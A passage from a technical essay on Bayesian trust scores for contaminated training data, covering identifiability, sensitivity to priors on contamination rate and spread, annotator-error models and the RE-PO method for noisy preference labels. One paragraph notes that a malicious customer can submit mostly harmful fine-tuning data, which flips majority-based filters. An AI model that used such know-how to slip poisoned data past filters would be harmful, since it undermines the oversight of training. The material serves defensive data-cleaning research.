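More respondents would pin down P(yes) and nothing else. Suppose unlimited students answered and exactly 20 percent said yes. The priors above would then leave a 90 percent interval for ε of roughly 0.02 to 0.17, compared with 0.02 to 0.23 before anyone had answered. A yes would have a probability of about 0.39 of being false, but this is an average over values of ε that individually imply anything from 0.08 to 0.79. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) describes the general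 pattern: the data locate a region of possible values, and the prior settles everything within it. *On Bayesian Oracle Properties* (2015) cites an example where the posterior ends up uniform over an interval that never shrinks. (How far the scores move when the priors change is the subject of the next section.)

Leaving ε out of the analysis does not avoid the problem. *Relaxation Penalties and Priors for Plausible Modeling of Nonidentified Bias Sources* (2010) discusses mothers' reports of whether they took antibiotics, and points out that a conventional analysis assumes with certainty that every report is correct, "an extreme prior which no one holds". Verdinelli and Wasserman mention that one could allow different switching rates for yes and for no, which seems realistic for a question about violence. The Gibbs sampler would be no harder to run, as they note, but there would be three unknowns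 and still only one observed number, and the software would give no warning of this.

### Which source is the bad one

The last two rows of the table look absurd only because of what we already believe about students. Replacing r with 1 − r and ε with 1 − ε leaves P(yes) unchanged. The general mixture has the same symmetry, since swapping f with g and ε with 1 − ε leaves m unchanged. So even when a model splits a file perfectly into two sources, we cannot tell from the file alone which one is clean.

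The usual solution is the majority assumption that ε is below one half, so the larger source is the clean one. The beta(2, 18) prior makes this assumption softly, by giving almost no probability to values of ε above 0.8. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, need only a version for the two classes together, in which the share of wrong labels among items marked 0 plus the share among items marked 1 is less than 1, so nearly all of one group can be wrong if the other is nearly clean.

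Newer methods have the same problem. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) fits a reward model to the preferences of several experts while estimating how far to trust each one. Trust can be negative for an expert who answers in reverse. The paper shows that the data determine the rewards and trust values only up to a common sign (and a harmless constant in the rewards), because reversing the sign of every reward and every expert's trust leaves the predictions unchanged.

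When more than half the examples are contaminated, assuming that most are clean turns every trust score t into 1 − t. A filter then keeps the contaminated examples and discards the clean ones, and it makes more of these errors when the model separates the two sources better. This matters for fine-tuning because a malicious customer can submit mostly harmful data. In the Stanford example, all 10 examples were harmful.

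In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) studied what a learner can still do when the data alone cannot separate clean points from contaminated ones. In their example, half the points in a file are real and the other half follow the same distribution shifted by a large amount. No method can tell which half is real, but a method could report an answer for each. In list-decodable learning, the algorithm returns a short list of answers and guarantees that at least one is close to the truth. For estimating a mean, the list needs about 1/(1 − ε) entries, where ε is the contaminated fraction, so about five if only 20 percent of the data is clean. Roughly speaking, each serious candidate has to account for a share 1 − ε of the file, which limits how many separate candidates there can be. Fake points can't move the estimate much unless they are far from the real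 ones, in which case they form groups of their own.

The semi-verified model adds a few data points that someone has verified as real. The number of verified points the learner needs to choose among L candidates grows only with the logarithm of L. Each verified point tends to fit the right candidate better than a wrong one, and these advantages multiply, so the learner rules out wrong candidates exponentially fast.

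The candidates in these short lists are rather inaccurate when clean data is scarce. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, showed that a longer list can fix this when the clean data is normal with a known spread. The list length needed to get within a distance d of the true mean grows roughly as the exponential of log²(1/(1 − ε))/d², regardless of the number of dimensions. Choosing from the list still takes few verified points, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. Like classical robust statistics, these methods assume nothing about g, so they produce no trust scores.

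### Assumptions that restore identification

The oldest remedy is to assume a parametric form for the sources, and the models for Darwin's plants could work only because they did this. Punzo and McNicholas cite proofs from the 1960s that mixtures of normal distributions are identifiable. *Parameter recovery in two-component contamination mixtures* (2016) proves that if f is known and g is a shifted copy of it, the mixture determines both ε and the shift, whatever the shape of f.

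The drawback is that the assumed form determines what counts as contamination. Someone who thinks that clean measurements naturally have heavy tails can take the whole mixture m as f and set ε to 0. Both descriptions give the same m, so no measurements can distinguish them. *A finite mixture model approach to regression under covariate misclassification* (2016) has a similar example, in which the responses of people recorded as belonging to one group have two separate peaks. The second peak must come from people recorded in the wrong group, but only because the model allows each true group a single peak.

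Strong assumptions can still work well. Perini, Bürkner and Klami (2022), in *Estimating the Contamination Factor's Distribution in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, estimated ε from unlabelled data on 22 datasets with an average error of 0.026, compared with 0.033 for the best of 21 alternatives. Their method scores each observation with ten anomaly detectors and groups observations with similar scores. It assumes that each group is either all normal or all anomalous, that the highest-scoring groups are the most likely to be anomalous, and that ε is at most 0.25. The user also supplies the probability that the dataset has no anomalies and the probability that it has many. Perini and colleagues attribute the method's success to these built-in assumptions, which seems right.

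Informative features can also help. If the students' true answers depended strongly on age, for example, then at some ages almost nobody would have beaten anyone up, and the yes answers that remained would have to be errors. *On the global identifiability of logistic regression models with misclassified outcomes* (Duan, Ning and colleagues, 2021) works out exactly when this succeeds for logistic regression, which models the probability of a yes as an S-shaped curve. If there is only one feature, it must take at least four different values and affect the outcome. Having more free quantities in the data than unknowns is not enough. The paper shows that a model of a viral infection with seven free quantities and six unknowns is identifiable only if all three of its risk factors have an effect. The method also assumes that the curve has the right shape, that a majority condition holds, and that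 errors are unrelated to the features, which would be false if older students lied more.

de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, do without the curve. For each class they look for a group of items that carry that class's label as consistently as possible, and read the error rates off the other labels in the group. This works if some items belong to their class beyond doubt, which is irreducibility in another form. They prove that the estimate's random error shrinks as the file grows, but if no such items exist, a bias remains however large the file is. They also still assume that each recorded label is likeliest for items that truly belong to its class.

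A third approach is to collect several labels for the same item. If the researchers asked each student twice and the errors were independent, the two answers would disagree with probability 2ε(1 − ε), which is 9.5 percent when ε is 0.05 and 18 percent when it is 0.10. The disagreement rate therefore determines ε, up to the swap with 1 − ε. If error rates vary by annotator and between yes and no, two labels are not enough. Three annotators produce seven free frequencies, which matches the seven unknowns (two error rates per annotator, plus the true rate). *InstanT* (2023) states the general result that three informative labels are necessary and sufficient. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) points out that this requires every annotator to be informative on every item, which rules out anyone who guesses at random.

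The labels must also be independent, which is harder to achieve. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) proves, for a setting with several related labels per item, that three labels are not enough if two of them remain dependent once the true label is known. For example, if researchers ask students twice whether they have been in a fight, a student who lies the first time will probably tell the same lie again. The two answers would agree, so the researchers would conclude that hardly anyone was lying.

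### The case for a trusted reference set

For language data, the remedies above are hard to justify. Nobody has a credible formula for the distribution of good customer service replies, and annotators who read the same misleading answer may well make the same mistake. A trusted reference set requires weaker assumptions. If its examples are draws from f, the trainer can use them to estimate f and identify which of the two sources is clean, so the majority assumption is no longer needed. The part of g that resembles f is still a problem, which the irreducibility condition addresses.

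The phrase "draws from f" is easy to satisfy on paper and hard in practice. A provider might assemble a reference set of carefully written, harmless answers and use it to judge a customer's file full of slang and half-sentences. The examples in the set are all good, but they are draws from a different f, and the customer's legitimate data will look contaminated. Size is less of a worry, at least where the choice is among a few candidates, as Charikar and colleagues showed. (The section on fine-tuning examples covers an experiment that takes the reference set away.)

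Checking a random sample of the untrusted file gives direct evidence about ε and g, which a clean reference set cannot. If a reviewer inspects 200 random examples and finds 10 contaminated, the estimate of ε is 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.015, and it does not assume irreducibility. The reviewer's labels can also be used to count a method's mistakes. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of methods for cleaning preference data, had no such labels, so it judged each method by the behaviour of a model trained on the cleaned data. It could not measure how many bad labels a method caught or how many good ones it discarded, and it calls for a benchmark with partly verified labels.

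An audit requires a reviewer who can recognise a contaminant. A reviewer can probably recognise a harmful answer just by reading it, but not a reply pasted in from another bookshop's log.

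## How prior choices change the scores

A provider with no trusted reference set or audited sample has to rely on assumptions instead. The outlier models require assumptions about the contamination fraction ε, the spread of the contaminating distribution g, and the prior on the clean distribution f. A wrong ε is usually easy to correct afterwards, but a badly chosen g is harder to notice because it can make gross errors look clean.

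### The spread of the contaminating distribution

Under the inflated-variance model, where g is τ times as wide as f, a point z standard errors from the centre has the likelihood ratio

g(y)/f(y) = (1/τ) exp[(z²/2)(1 − 1/τ²)]

Take a measurement four standard errors out. A clean source produces one that extreme about once in 16,000 draws, so most people would call it suspicious. The model's verdict depends on τ:

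| τ | Likelihood ratio at z = 4 | Contamination probability if ε = 0.05 | Contamination probability if ε = 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 202 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 433 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 146 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

Every row uses the same measurement. With ε = 0.05, a trainer who sets τ to 5 is nearly sure that the data is bad, while a trainer who sets τ to 1,000 keeps it.

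### Why a vague g makes every point look clean

A large τ amounts to a strong prediction that bad points fall far from the centre, although it may seem to express ignorance about where they fall. With τ = 1,000, g puts only 0.4 percent of its probability within five standard deviations of the centre, and contaminants typically land hundreds of standard deviations away. A point at four standard deviations is unlikely under both g and the clean distribution, but Bayes' rule uses only the ratio of the two likelihoods. As τ grows, the exponential factor in that ratio levels off at exp(z²/2) while 1/τ keeps shrinking, so the ratio for any given point eventually falls to zero.

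Statisticians know this effect from hypothesis testing, where the null hypothesis is that some quantity is exactly zero (here, that a measurement has no shift) and the alternative spreads its prior over a range of values. It is often called the Lindley-Bartlett or Jeffreys-Lindley paradox, though Lovric argues in *What the Jeffreys–Lindley Paradox Really Is* (2025) that this conflates two results. In 1957, Dennis Lindley showed that if the prior stays fixed and the sample grows while the result remains just significant, the probability of the null hypothesis approaches 1. Maurice Bartlett replied the same year that Lindley's formula had left out the width of the prior, and that making this width infinite gives the "silly answer" that the null hypothesis is certain whatever the data.

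The table shows Bartlett's effect, which *Bayesian hypothesis tests with diffuse priors* (2017) traces to the normalising constants of the priors. Here, that constant is 1/τ. A bigger file doesn't remove the effect, because each contaminant has its own shift and only one observation informs it.

*The Bayes factor reversal paradox* (Lovric, 2025) calculates where the evidence changes direction. Its formula is the reciprocal of the likelihood ratio above, applied to a test of whether a mean is zero. For a point more than one standard error out, the evidence for contamination is strongest when τ = z. It weakens as τ increases further, and past a "flip point" the same observation counts as evidence that the point is clean. The flip point is τ ≈ 7 for z = 2 and τ ≈ 90 for z = 3, and the same equation gives τ ≈ 2,980 for z = 4.

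Lovric thinks the reversal seriously undermines the claim that Bayes factors are objective, but the reversal itself matters less for trust scores. In Lovric's main example, z = 2 and two analysts have priors corresponding to τ of 5.7 and 10.7. Their likelihood ratios are 1.2 and 0.68, on opposite sides of 1, but with ε = 0.05 the contamination probabilities are 0.06 and 0.03, so both analysts keep the point. At z = 4, the score drops sharply as τ increases, long before the likelihood ratio falls below 1.

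The Darwin data may contain an example of this. The 15 plant differences have a standard deviation of about 38, and Verdinelli and Wasserman state a prior for the shifts with a standard deviation of 1,000, which amounts to a τ of roughly 25 to 50. Summing directly over the possible sets of contaminated plants under that prior, with ε = 0.05, gives a probability of about 0.88 that no plant is contaminated and only 0.07 that the plant with a difference of −67 is, though nearly everyone who has analysed these data regards that plant as suspect. The published probabilities were 0.435 and almost 0.40. The discrepancy may have arisen because the chains of 15 sweeps were too short or because the program used a narrower prior than the one in print.

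### Choosing a spread

Freeman ran into the same difficulty when comparing three outlier models in *On the number of outliers in data from a linear model* (1980). Wallace describes the three models in *On the identification of outliers in a simple model*, an undated manuscript from the 1980s. Box and Tiao's model is the inflated-variance model with a known τ. Abraham and Box's model shifts every bad observation by the same unknown amount, so it cannot represent errors in both directions. Guttman, Dutter and Freeman's model gives each bad observation its own shift, drawn from a distribution that the user specifies. All three models treat ε as known.

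On two test datasets, Freeman found that most of the priors hardly affected the answers. The exception was the prior on the size of the errors, where "even a slightly 'wrong' prior can be very misleading". Freeman added that a suitable prior is hard to find when errors can be positive or negative. This is probably because a single normal prior covering both directions has to be centred on zero, which makes small errors the most probable. Widening the prior to cover large errors brings back the 1/τ penalty.

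For the simplest case, Wallace preferred a flat g, under which a bad value can fall anywhere in a range of width R. The likelihood ratio is then (σ√(2π)/R) exp(z²/2), and doubling R halves the odds of contamination, so Bartlett's effect remains. But a person can look up R, for example from the range of a measuring instrument. If the range is 100 times σ, the point at z = 4 has a likelihood ratio of 75 and, with ε = 0.05, a contamination probability of 0.80.

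Another remedy is to give τ its own prior. Suppose log τ is uniformly distributed, with τ between 1 and 1,000. Averaging the likelihood ratio over this prior gives 135 at z = 4, and a contamination probability of 0.88 when ε = 0.05. Extending the upper limit to a million lowers the probability only to 0.78, whereas fixing τ at a million would make it practically zero. The probability falls so little because the modest values of τ, which fit the point well, still have a reasonable share of the prior probability. This seems to me the better default when the size of the errors is unknown.

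Chakraborty, Datta and Mandal (2017), in *Robust Hierarchical Bayes Small Area Estimation*, show that a prior can be too vague. Bayesians often use improper priors, whose total probability is infinite, and rely on the data to produce a posterior whose total probability is 1. That fails for the variance of g if no observation comes from g, because the data then contain no information about it. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore tie the larger variance to the smaller one. Under their prior, the chance that τ² exceeds x is 1/x, so τ exceeds 2 with probability 0.25 and exceeds 10 with probability 0.01.

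### The prior on the clean model

A trainer's beliefs about f enter the score through z, which depends on the centre and spread of the clean data. Because the likelihood ratio contains the exponential of z², small disagreements about σ have large effects. For Darwin's −67, with the centre fixed at 25, τ = 5 and ε = 0.05, the contamination probability is 0.996 if σ is 20, 0.49 if σ is 30, and 0.12 if σ is 40. Halving σ from 40 to 20 multiplies the odds by about 2,000, as much as raising ε from 0.05 to 0.99 would.

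The priors in the Darwin analysis were nearly flat, so the estimate of σ depended almost entirely on 15 numbers, which did not determine it decisively. In the fusion experiment, σ was an input, taken from the error bars the instruments reported. That removes the ambiguity, but if the error bars are half as large as they should be, every z doubles and an ordinary deviation of two standard errors appears as four.

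A file with thousands of clean observations gives precise estimates of the centre and spread of f, so the prior on them stops mattering. More data doesn't correct a wrong assumption about the shape of f, so a trainer who models heavy-tailed clean data as normal will keep flagging clean observations in the tails, however large the file is.

### Changing ε moves the levels and keeps the ranking

Now hold f and g fixed and change only ε. Taking logarithms of Bayes' rule in its odds form gives

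ln(posterior odds) = ln[ε/(1 − ε)] + ln[g(y)/f(y)]

The first term is the same for every observation, so changing ε shifts all the log-odds by the same amount without reordering the examples from most to least suspicious.

The shift is also easy to undo. To convert a contamination probability p from an old ε to a new one, compute the ratio of the prior odds,

k = [ε_new/(1 − ε_new)] ÷ [ε_old/(1 − ε_old)]

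and then

p_new = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

Suppose a provider scored a file with ε = 0.10, and an audit later suggests 0.01. The prior odds fall from 1/9 to 1/99, so k is 1/11. An example that scored 0.5 had posterior odds of 1. Multiplying by k gives odds of 1/11, which is a contamination probability of 1/12, or about 0.083. An example that scored 0.99 drops only to 0.90. The provider can correct every score in the file this way without running the model again.

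The correction matters when a provider uses the values of the scores rather than only their ranking. A provider who always removes the 50 most suspicious examples will remove the same 50 under any ε. A provider who removes every example with a probability of being bad above 0.5, or who uses the trust scores as data weights, will treat the file differently when ε changes. With τ = 20, raising ε from 0.003 to 0.05 lowers the point at which a measurement becomes more likely bad than good from 4.2 standard errors to 3.5. Calibration also depends on the scores' values, so a wrong ε can make them poorly calibrated even when the ranking is perfect.

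### When the ranking changes too

The ranking is guaranteed to stay the same only while f and g are fixed, and most methods estimate at least f from the same data. A higher ε makes the model give less weight to Darwin's two low plants, which moves the estimated mean from 20.9 towards 33.0. This can swap the ranks of the plants at 56 and 8, though neither was ever seriously suspect. The plant at 56 is farther from 20.9 (35 against 13), but the plant at 8 is farther from 33.0 (25 against 23).

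Changing τ leaves the ranking alone when every item is a single measurement with the same σ, since a larger |z| always means a larger likelihood ratio. It can reorder items that contain different numbers of measurements, because a wide g pays the factor 1/τ once for each. Compare a record with one measurement at four standard errors and a record with four independent measurements at 2.75 each:

| τ | Likelihood ratio, one measurement at 4 | Likelihood ratio, four measurements at 2.75 |
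|---|---|---|
| 5 | 433 | about 3,200 |
| 20 | 146 | 22 |

The longer record is more suspicious than the shorter one when τ is 5, but less suspicious when τ is 20. Training examples vary widely in length, so a similar reversal could easily occur with text.

Rankings can also change when different items have different priors. In *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a method for preference labels, each annotator's reliability acts as the prior for that annotator's labels, so lowering one annotator's reliability makes only that annotator's labels more suspect. The correction formula does not apply to the Bayesian Data Scheduler (Hu and colleagues), which has a prior on the data weights themselves.

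### Letting the data estimate ε

Instead of fixing ε, a trainer can give it a prior and let the file inform it. Verdinelli and Wasserman did this for Darwin's plants. They chose a beta distribution with mean 0.05, the value they had used before, and a 99 percent probability that ε is below one half. The results changed as follows:

| Number of contaminated plants | Probability with ε fixed at 0.05 | Probability with ε unknown |
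|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.435 | 0.670 |
| 1 | 0.335 | 0.110 |
| 2 | 0.180 | 0.095 |
| 3 | 0.035 | 0.060 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 0.045 |

The posterior for the mean μ was essentially the same in both analyses. The probability that −67 is contaminated fell somewhat.

Most of the rise from 0.435 to 0.670 comes from the prior. With ε fixed at 0.05, the prior probability that 15 plants are all clean is 0.46. Under the beta prior it is 0.72, because more than half of that prior lies below ε = 0.01. The data lowered both figures slightly. Two priors with the same mean can give considerably different probabilities that a file is clean.

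The rest of the table reflects a second difference. When ε is unknown, each contaminated plant is evidence that contamination is common, so it raises the probability that other plants are contaminated, which doesn't happen when ε is fixed. If a sweep of the Gibbs sampler ends with no plants marked as contaminated, the sampler draws the next ε from a distribution with mean 0.01. If two are marked, the mean is 0.12. Contaminants therefore tend to appear together or not at all, which is why exactly one contaminated plant became less probable while three and four became more probable.

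Verdinelli and Wasserman were reassured that the analysis did not depend too much on the prior. That is fair for μ, their main interest. It is less reassuring for someone who wants to know whether the file is contaminated, because changing the prior changed that answer from "probably" to "probably not".

Chakraborty and colleagues used a much less sceptical prior in small-area estimation, which predicts averages for small regions from a few samples in each. Their data were the hectares of corn in 37 sampled segments of farmland across 12 Iowa counties. They modelled the errors as a mixture of two normal distributions with the same centre and different variances, and gave the mixing share ε a uniform prior, which has a mean of 0.5.

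A long-suspected segment in Hardin County received a contamination probability of 0.86. Chakraborty and colleagues then removed it and reran the model. The other segments looked unremarkable, with no standardised residual beyond three, yet their contamination probabilities all lay between 0.44 and 0.64.

Without the outlier, the two variances were similar (posterior means of 121 and 231), so the likelihood ratios were close to 1 and the scores stayed near the prior. The posterior for the mixing share also looked like its uniform prior. Chakraborty and colleagues correctly concluded that there were probably no outliers left. But a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would have discarded good segments. The correction formula, which is only approximate when ε is unknown, converts the scores to about 0.04 to 0.09 at ε = 0.05.

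The predictions of corn area varied much less than the labels. On the reduced data, the mixture and an ordinary model without outliers gave predictions within about 2 hectares of each other in every county. As with Darwin's plants, a model can estimate the clean source well even when its scores for individual items mostly reflect the prior.

### Dirichlet process priors

A Dirichlet process mixture sorts observations into clusters and lets the number of clusters grow with the data, rather than fixing the number of sources at two. Its precision parameter, a, controls how readily new clusters form. After n observations, the next one starts a new cluster with probability a/(a + n) and otherwise joins an existing cluster with probability proportional to that cluster's size.

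Shotwell and Slate (2011), in *Bayesian Outlier Detection with Dirichlet Process Mixtures*, find the most probable division of the data into clusters and treat observations in very small clusters as outliers. They use the precision parameter to set how much evidence is needed to prefer a division with outliers over one with fewer or none.

Moving one observation out of a cluster of m and into a cluster of its own multiplies the prior probability of the division by a/(m − 1), where a is the precision parameter. This factor plays the same role as the prior odds ε/(1 − ε). If a file of 1,000 examples otherwise forms one cluster, a = 10 corresponds to an ε of about 0.01 for each example, but in a file of 100,000 it corresponds to about 0.0001. A precision parameter that worked on a small file may therefore be far too lenient on a large one. The model also needs a distribution for the contents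 of new clusters. If that distribution is very vague, Bartlett's effect returns and outliers stay in the main cluster.

Camerlenghi, Corradin and Ongaro (2021), in *Contaminated Gibbs-type priors*, separate the two roles. They add a contaminating distribution with its own fixed weight to a Dirichlet process or a related model, so the chance that the next observation is a contaminant does not change as the file grows. Each observation also has an indicator of its source, as in the two-source models, so it can be given a probability of being a contaminant, which Shotwell and Slate's best division does not provide. But in Camerlenghi and colleagues' model every contaminant stands alone, so fifty harmful examples written in one style would look like a legitimate cluster.

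### Reporting a range of scores

If several priors are defensible, a trainer can report the results from all of them. Robust Bayesian analysis, also called Bayesian sensitivity analysis, applies Bayes' rule to each prior in a class that seems reasonable and gives the lowest and highest results. The choice of prior hardly matters if this range is narrow, but a wide range means the data are not enough to settle the question.

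Suppose a trainer is willing to say only that ε is between 0.01 and 0.10 and τ between 3 and 30. With f held fixed, the contamination probabilities are:

| Distance from the centre (standard errors) | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0003 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.9997 |

Every prior in this class leads to keeping a point at two standard errors and rejecting one at five. At three, the decision depends on the prior, and a single number such as 0.3 would not show this.

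One objection is that someone still has to choose the class. Widening it affects the lowest and highest contamination probabilities differently. If τ can be arbitrarily large, the lowest probability for every point falls to zero, by Bartlett's effect. The highest stays bounded because, for z above 1, the likelihood ratio reaches its maximum of exp[(z² − 1)/2]/z at τ = z. For a point at two standard errors this maximum is 2.24, so with ε at most 0.10 the contamination probability is at most 0.20 for every τ. A trainer who knows f but not how widely bad values scatter can therefore still conclude that points near the centre are probably sound, but cannot conclude that any point is probably contaminated, even one far from the centre.

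## Trust scores for human preference labels

Choosing the spread τ of the contaminating distribution was difficult for measurements, but it is unnecessary for preference labels because they have only two values. If a clean label favours response A with probability p, a flipped one favours it with probability 1 − p, so f determines g. The remaining unknowns are p and how often annotators record the wrong label. An estimate of p can come from other people's labels for the same pair or from a model trained on the whole file.

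### Several labels for the same item

The approach based on other people's labels comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated how often individual observers make mistakes in patient records, without knowing any patient's true condition. In their model every item has a hidden true label, and every annotator has a confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each recorded label for each true one. For a preference between responses A and B, it might look like this:

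| True preference | Annotator records A | Annotator records B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.4 |

This annotator leans towards A, perhaps because A appears first on the screen. Each B label is therefore fairly strong evidence for B (0.4/0.1, or 4 to 1), while each A label is weak evidence for A (0.9/0.6, or 1.5 to 1).

The model assumes that annotators err independently once the true label is fixed, so their likelihoods multiply. Suppose three annotators are right 90, 60 and 60 percent of the time, whichever response is better. The first records A and the other two record B. If A and B are equally common, the odds that A is truly preferred are

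(0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4

which is a probability of 0.8, although a majority vote would choose B. The first annotator's label has a trust score of 0.8, and the other two labels have scores of 0.2.

Annotators' error rates aren't known in advance, so Dawid and Skene used the EM algorithm to estimate them together with the hidden labels. *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, part of the guide to the statistical software Stan, suggests adding a prior. For two categories, this prior has an average accuracy of 0.83, equivalent to five correct answers for every wrong one. It favours annotators who do better than chance, which helps choose between two mirror-image solutions that fit the data equally well.

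Dawid and Skene described EM as "slow but sure", but a theory of its accuracy on this problem took decades. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) gives convergence rates and warns that, unlike majority voting, the method is sensitive to a wrong model. The model can be wrong, for example, because some items are harder than others, and an annotator who happens to get the hard ones will look careless. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) adds a difficulty term for each item to address this sort of problem.

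### One label for each pair

Many preference datasets have only one label per pair, so a label can't be checked against others. RE-PO, a method by Cao and colleagues, instead checks each label against the language model being trained.

It starts from the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which gives each response a reward r and sets

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(r_A − r_B)])

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 1.39 gives 0.8. Direct preference optimization (DPO) defines a response's reward as β log(π/π_ref), where π is the probability the model now assigns to the response, π_ref is the probability it assigned before this training, and β is a constant the trainer chooses.

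Let p be the probability that the model gives to the recorded preference, and η the annotator reliability. The trust score of the label is

w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)]

This is Bayes' rule with f = p, g = 1 − p and ε = 1 − η. In odds form, the model's odds multiply the annotator's odds:

| Annotator reliability η | Trust score if p = 0.5 | if p = 0.2 | if p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
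| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.67 |

When the model assigns both preferences equal probability (p = 0.5), the score equals the annotator's reliability, η. The score falls below one half only if p is less than 1 − η, meaning that the model assigns the opposite preference a probability greater than η.

RE-PO then trains on the loss −[w log p + (1 − w) log(1 − p)]. This pulls the reward gap towards the recorded preference with strength w − p, compared with 1 − p in ordinary DPO. For p = 0.2 and η = 0.9, the pull is 0.49 instead of 0.8. Whenever η is above one half, w is larger than p, so each step still pulls towards the recorded label, though very weakly when w is near 0. Cao and colleagues' statement that a score near 0 reverses the direction of training is therefore not quite right for a single step. The model moves away from a wrong label because of training on other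 pairs.

After each batch, RE-PO moves each annotator's η a tenth of the way towards the average trust score of that annotator's labels in the batch. RE-PO adds about 11 percent to training time on average.

### What RE-PO achieved

The main experiments used datasets without annotator names, so Cao and colleagues treated every label as the work of one virtual annotator. In that case η is simply one minus the contamination fraction of the file. They measured success on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares the trained model's answers with reference answers. The length-controlled win rate, in percent, corrects for the judge's taste for long answers:

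| Training loss | Mistral 7B: standard | Label smoothing | RE-PO | Llama 3 8B: standard | Label smoothing | RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5 | 29.7 | 35.5 | 40.8 | 41.3 | 44.1 |
| IPO | 30.8 | 29.7 | 32.9 | 43.6 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| SimPO | 28.3 | 26.5 | 30.4 | 44.5 | 48.1 | 46.9 |
| CPO | 26.3 | 28.5 | 27.6 | 35.9 | 35.3 | 40.1 |

IPO, SimPO and CPO are variants of DPO that use different losses. Label smoothing treats every label as equally and slightly uncertain, without trying to identify the wrong ones. RE-PO, which scores the labels, beat the standard loss in all eight comparisons and beat label smoothing in six. Label smoothing did better with CPO on Mistral and SimPO on Llama.

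The score is also harder to interpret for some of these losses. IPO minimises a squared error rather than a negative log-likelihood, so RE-PO has to construct p from the difference between the losses for the two possible labels. This gives a logistic curve whose steepness depends on β, a constant that trainers pick for other reasons.

The lowest scores seem to go to bad labels. In one pair, the prompt asked for the topic of a text as a single number. The response recorded as preferred gave the right number, then rambled through unrelated problems, some with wrong answers. The other response gave the number and a short explanation. RE-PO gave this label a trust score of 0.037. If η was about 0.9, the model must have given the recorded preference a probability of roughly 0.4 percent.

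A few good examples and a higher win rate do not show that the scores are accurate. Cao and colleagues came closer to testing accuracy. They treated GPT-4o's labels as the truth, flipped a known share of them in copies of a dataset, and trained a small model, Qwen2.5 0.5B. As the share of flipped labels increased, the estimated reliability closely followed the true reliability. In a second version with two annotators, the estimate fell for the noisy annotator and stayed the same for the other.

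That is decent evidence that RE-PO can measure how many of an annotator's labels are wrong. It doesn't show that the labels it scores low are the wrong ones. The added errors were also random flips, the kind of error the method assumes.

### Sensitivity to the starting reliability

The trainer has to give η a starting value. On Mistral with DPO, the choice had these effects:

| Starting η | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) |
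|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 30.9 | 31.7 |
| 0.9 | 35.5 | 33.0 |
| 0.75 | 31.1 | 33.3 |
| 0.55 | 31.4 | 32.0 |
| Standard DPO | 28.5 | 28.6 |

The 7-point gain in the main results comes from the best starting value, 0.9. The other three values gave gains of 2.4 to 2.9 points. Some of the difference may be luck, since AlpacaEval 2 has only 805 questions, so a raw win rate near 30 percent has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The raw win rate barely depends on the starting value. A gain of two to five points is probably a fairer summary for this model.

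Cao and colleagues tested a separate η for each annotator on MultiPref, a dataset with 227 named annotators. The length-controlled win rate rose from 28.8 to 31.8 for Mistral and from 36.7 to 41.1 for Llama. Gains were similar in size with a different judge model.

They then repeated the training with prior means for η of 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 and plotted the final reliabilities. As the prior mean rose, the main peak moved closer to 1 and narrowed, but every plot still had a tail of annotators with much lower reliability. So the data were enough to identify annotators whose labels clashed badly with the model, but the estimates for everyone else largely reflected the prior.

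The update rule explains why. When p is close to 0.5, the trust score is close to η, so averaging such scores barely changes η. For example, if an annotator flips a coin for every label and the model gives one response in each pair a probability of 0.6, half of the labels have p = 0.6 and half have p = 0.4. Starting from η = 0.99, one complete update lowers η to 0.989. If the model's probabilities were 0.95 and 0.05 instead, the same update would lower it to 0.92.

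### The convergence theorem and its premises

Cao and colleagues prove that repeating the update leads to the annotator's true reliability from any starting value strictly between 0 and 1. The proof uses the fact that if p is known for every pair, η is the only unknown, and the average of log[pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)] has a single peak as a function of η. This peak is at the true reliability, and EM converges to it.

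The theorem requires that the model's probabilities are not all exactly 0.5, which is easy to satisfy, although the coin-flipper shows how slow the climb can be when they are close to 0.5. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and complete updates repeated until nothing changes, whereas real training uses small batches and stops after a while. The starting value would not affect the result under the theorem's conditions, so the moving peak in the MultiPref plots means that training had not met them.

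The model also assumes that an annotator is equally reliable on every pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of assumption ungrounded. Suppose an annotator is right 95 percent of the time on short answers and 65 percent on long ones, and sees equal numbers of each. RE-PO would learn η = 0.8 and trust the labels on long answers too much. The paper's method, FA-DPO, uses the lengths of the responses, how hard they are to predict, and the gap between their rewards to predict the probability that each pair's label was flipped.

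The theorem's most important assumption is that the preference model is already correct. The theorem fixes p at its true value and lets only η vary, but in practice the trainer learns p from the same labels being examined.

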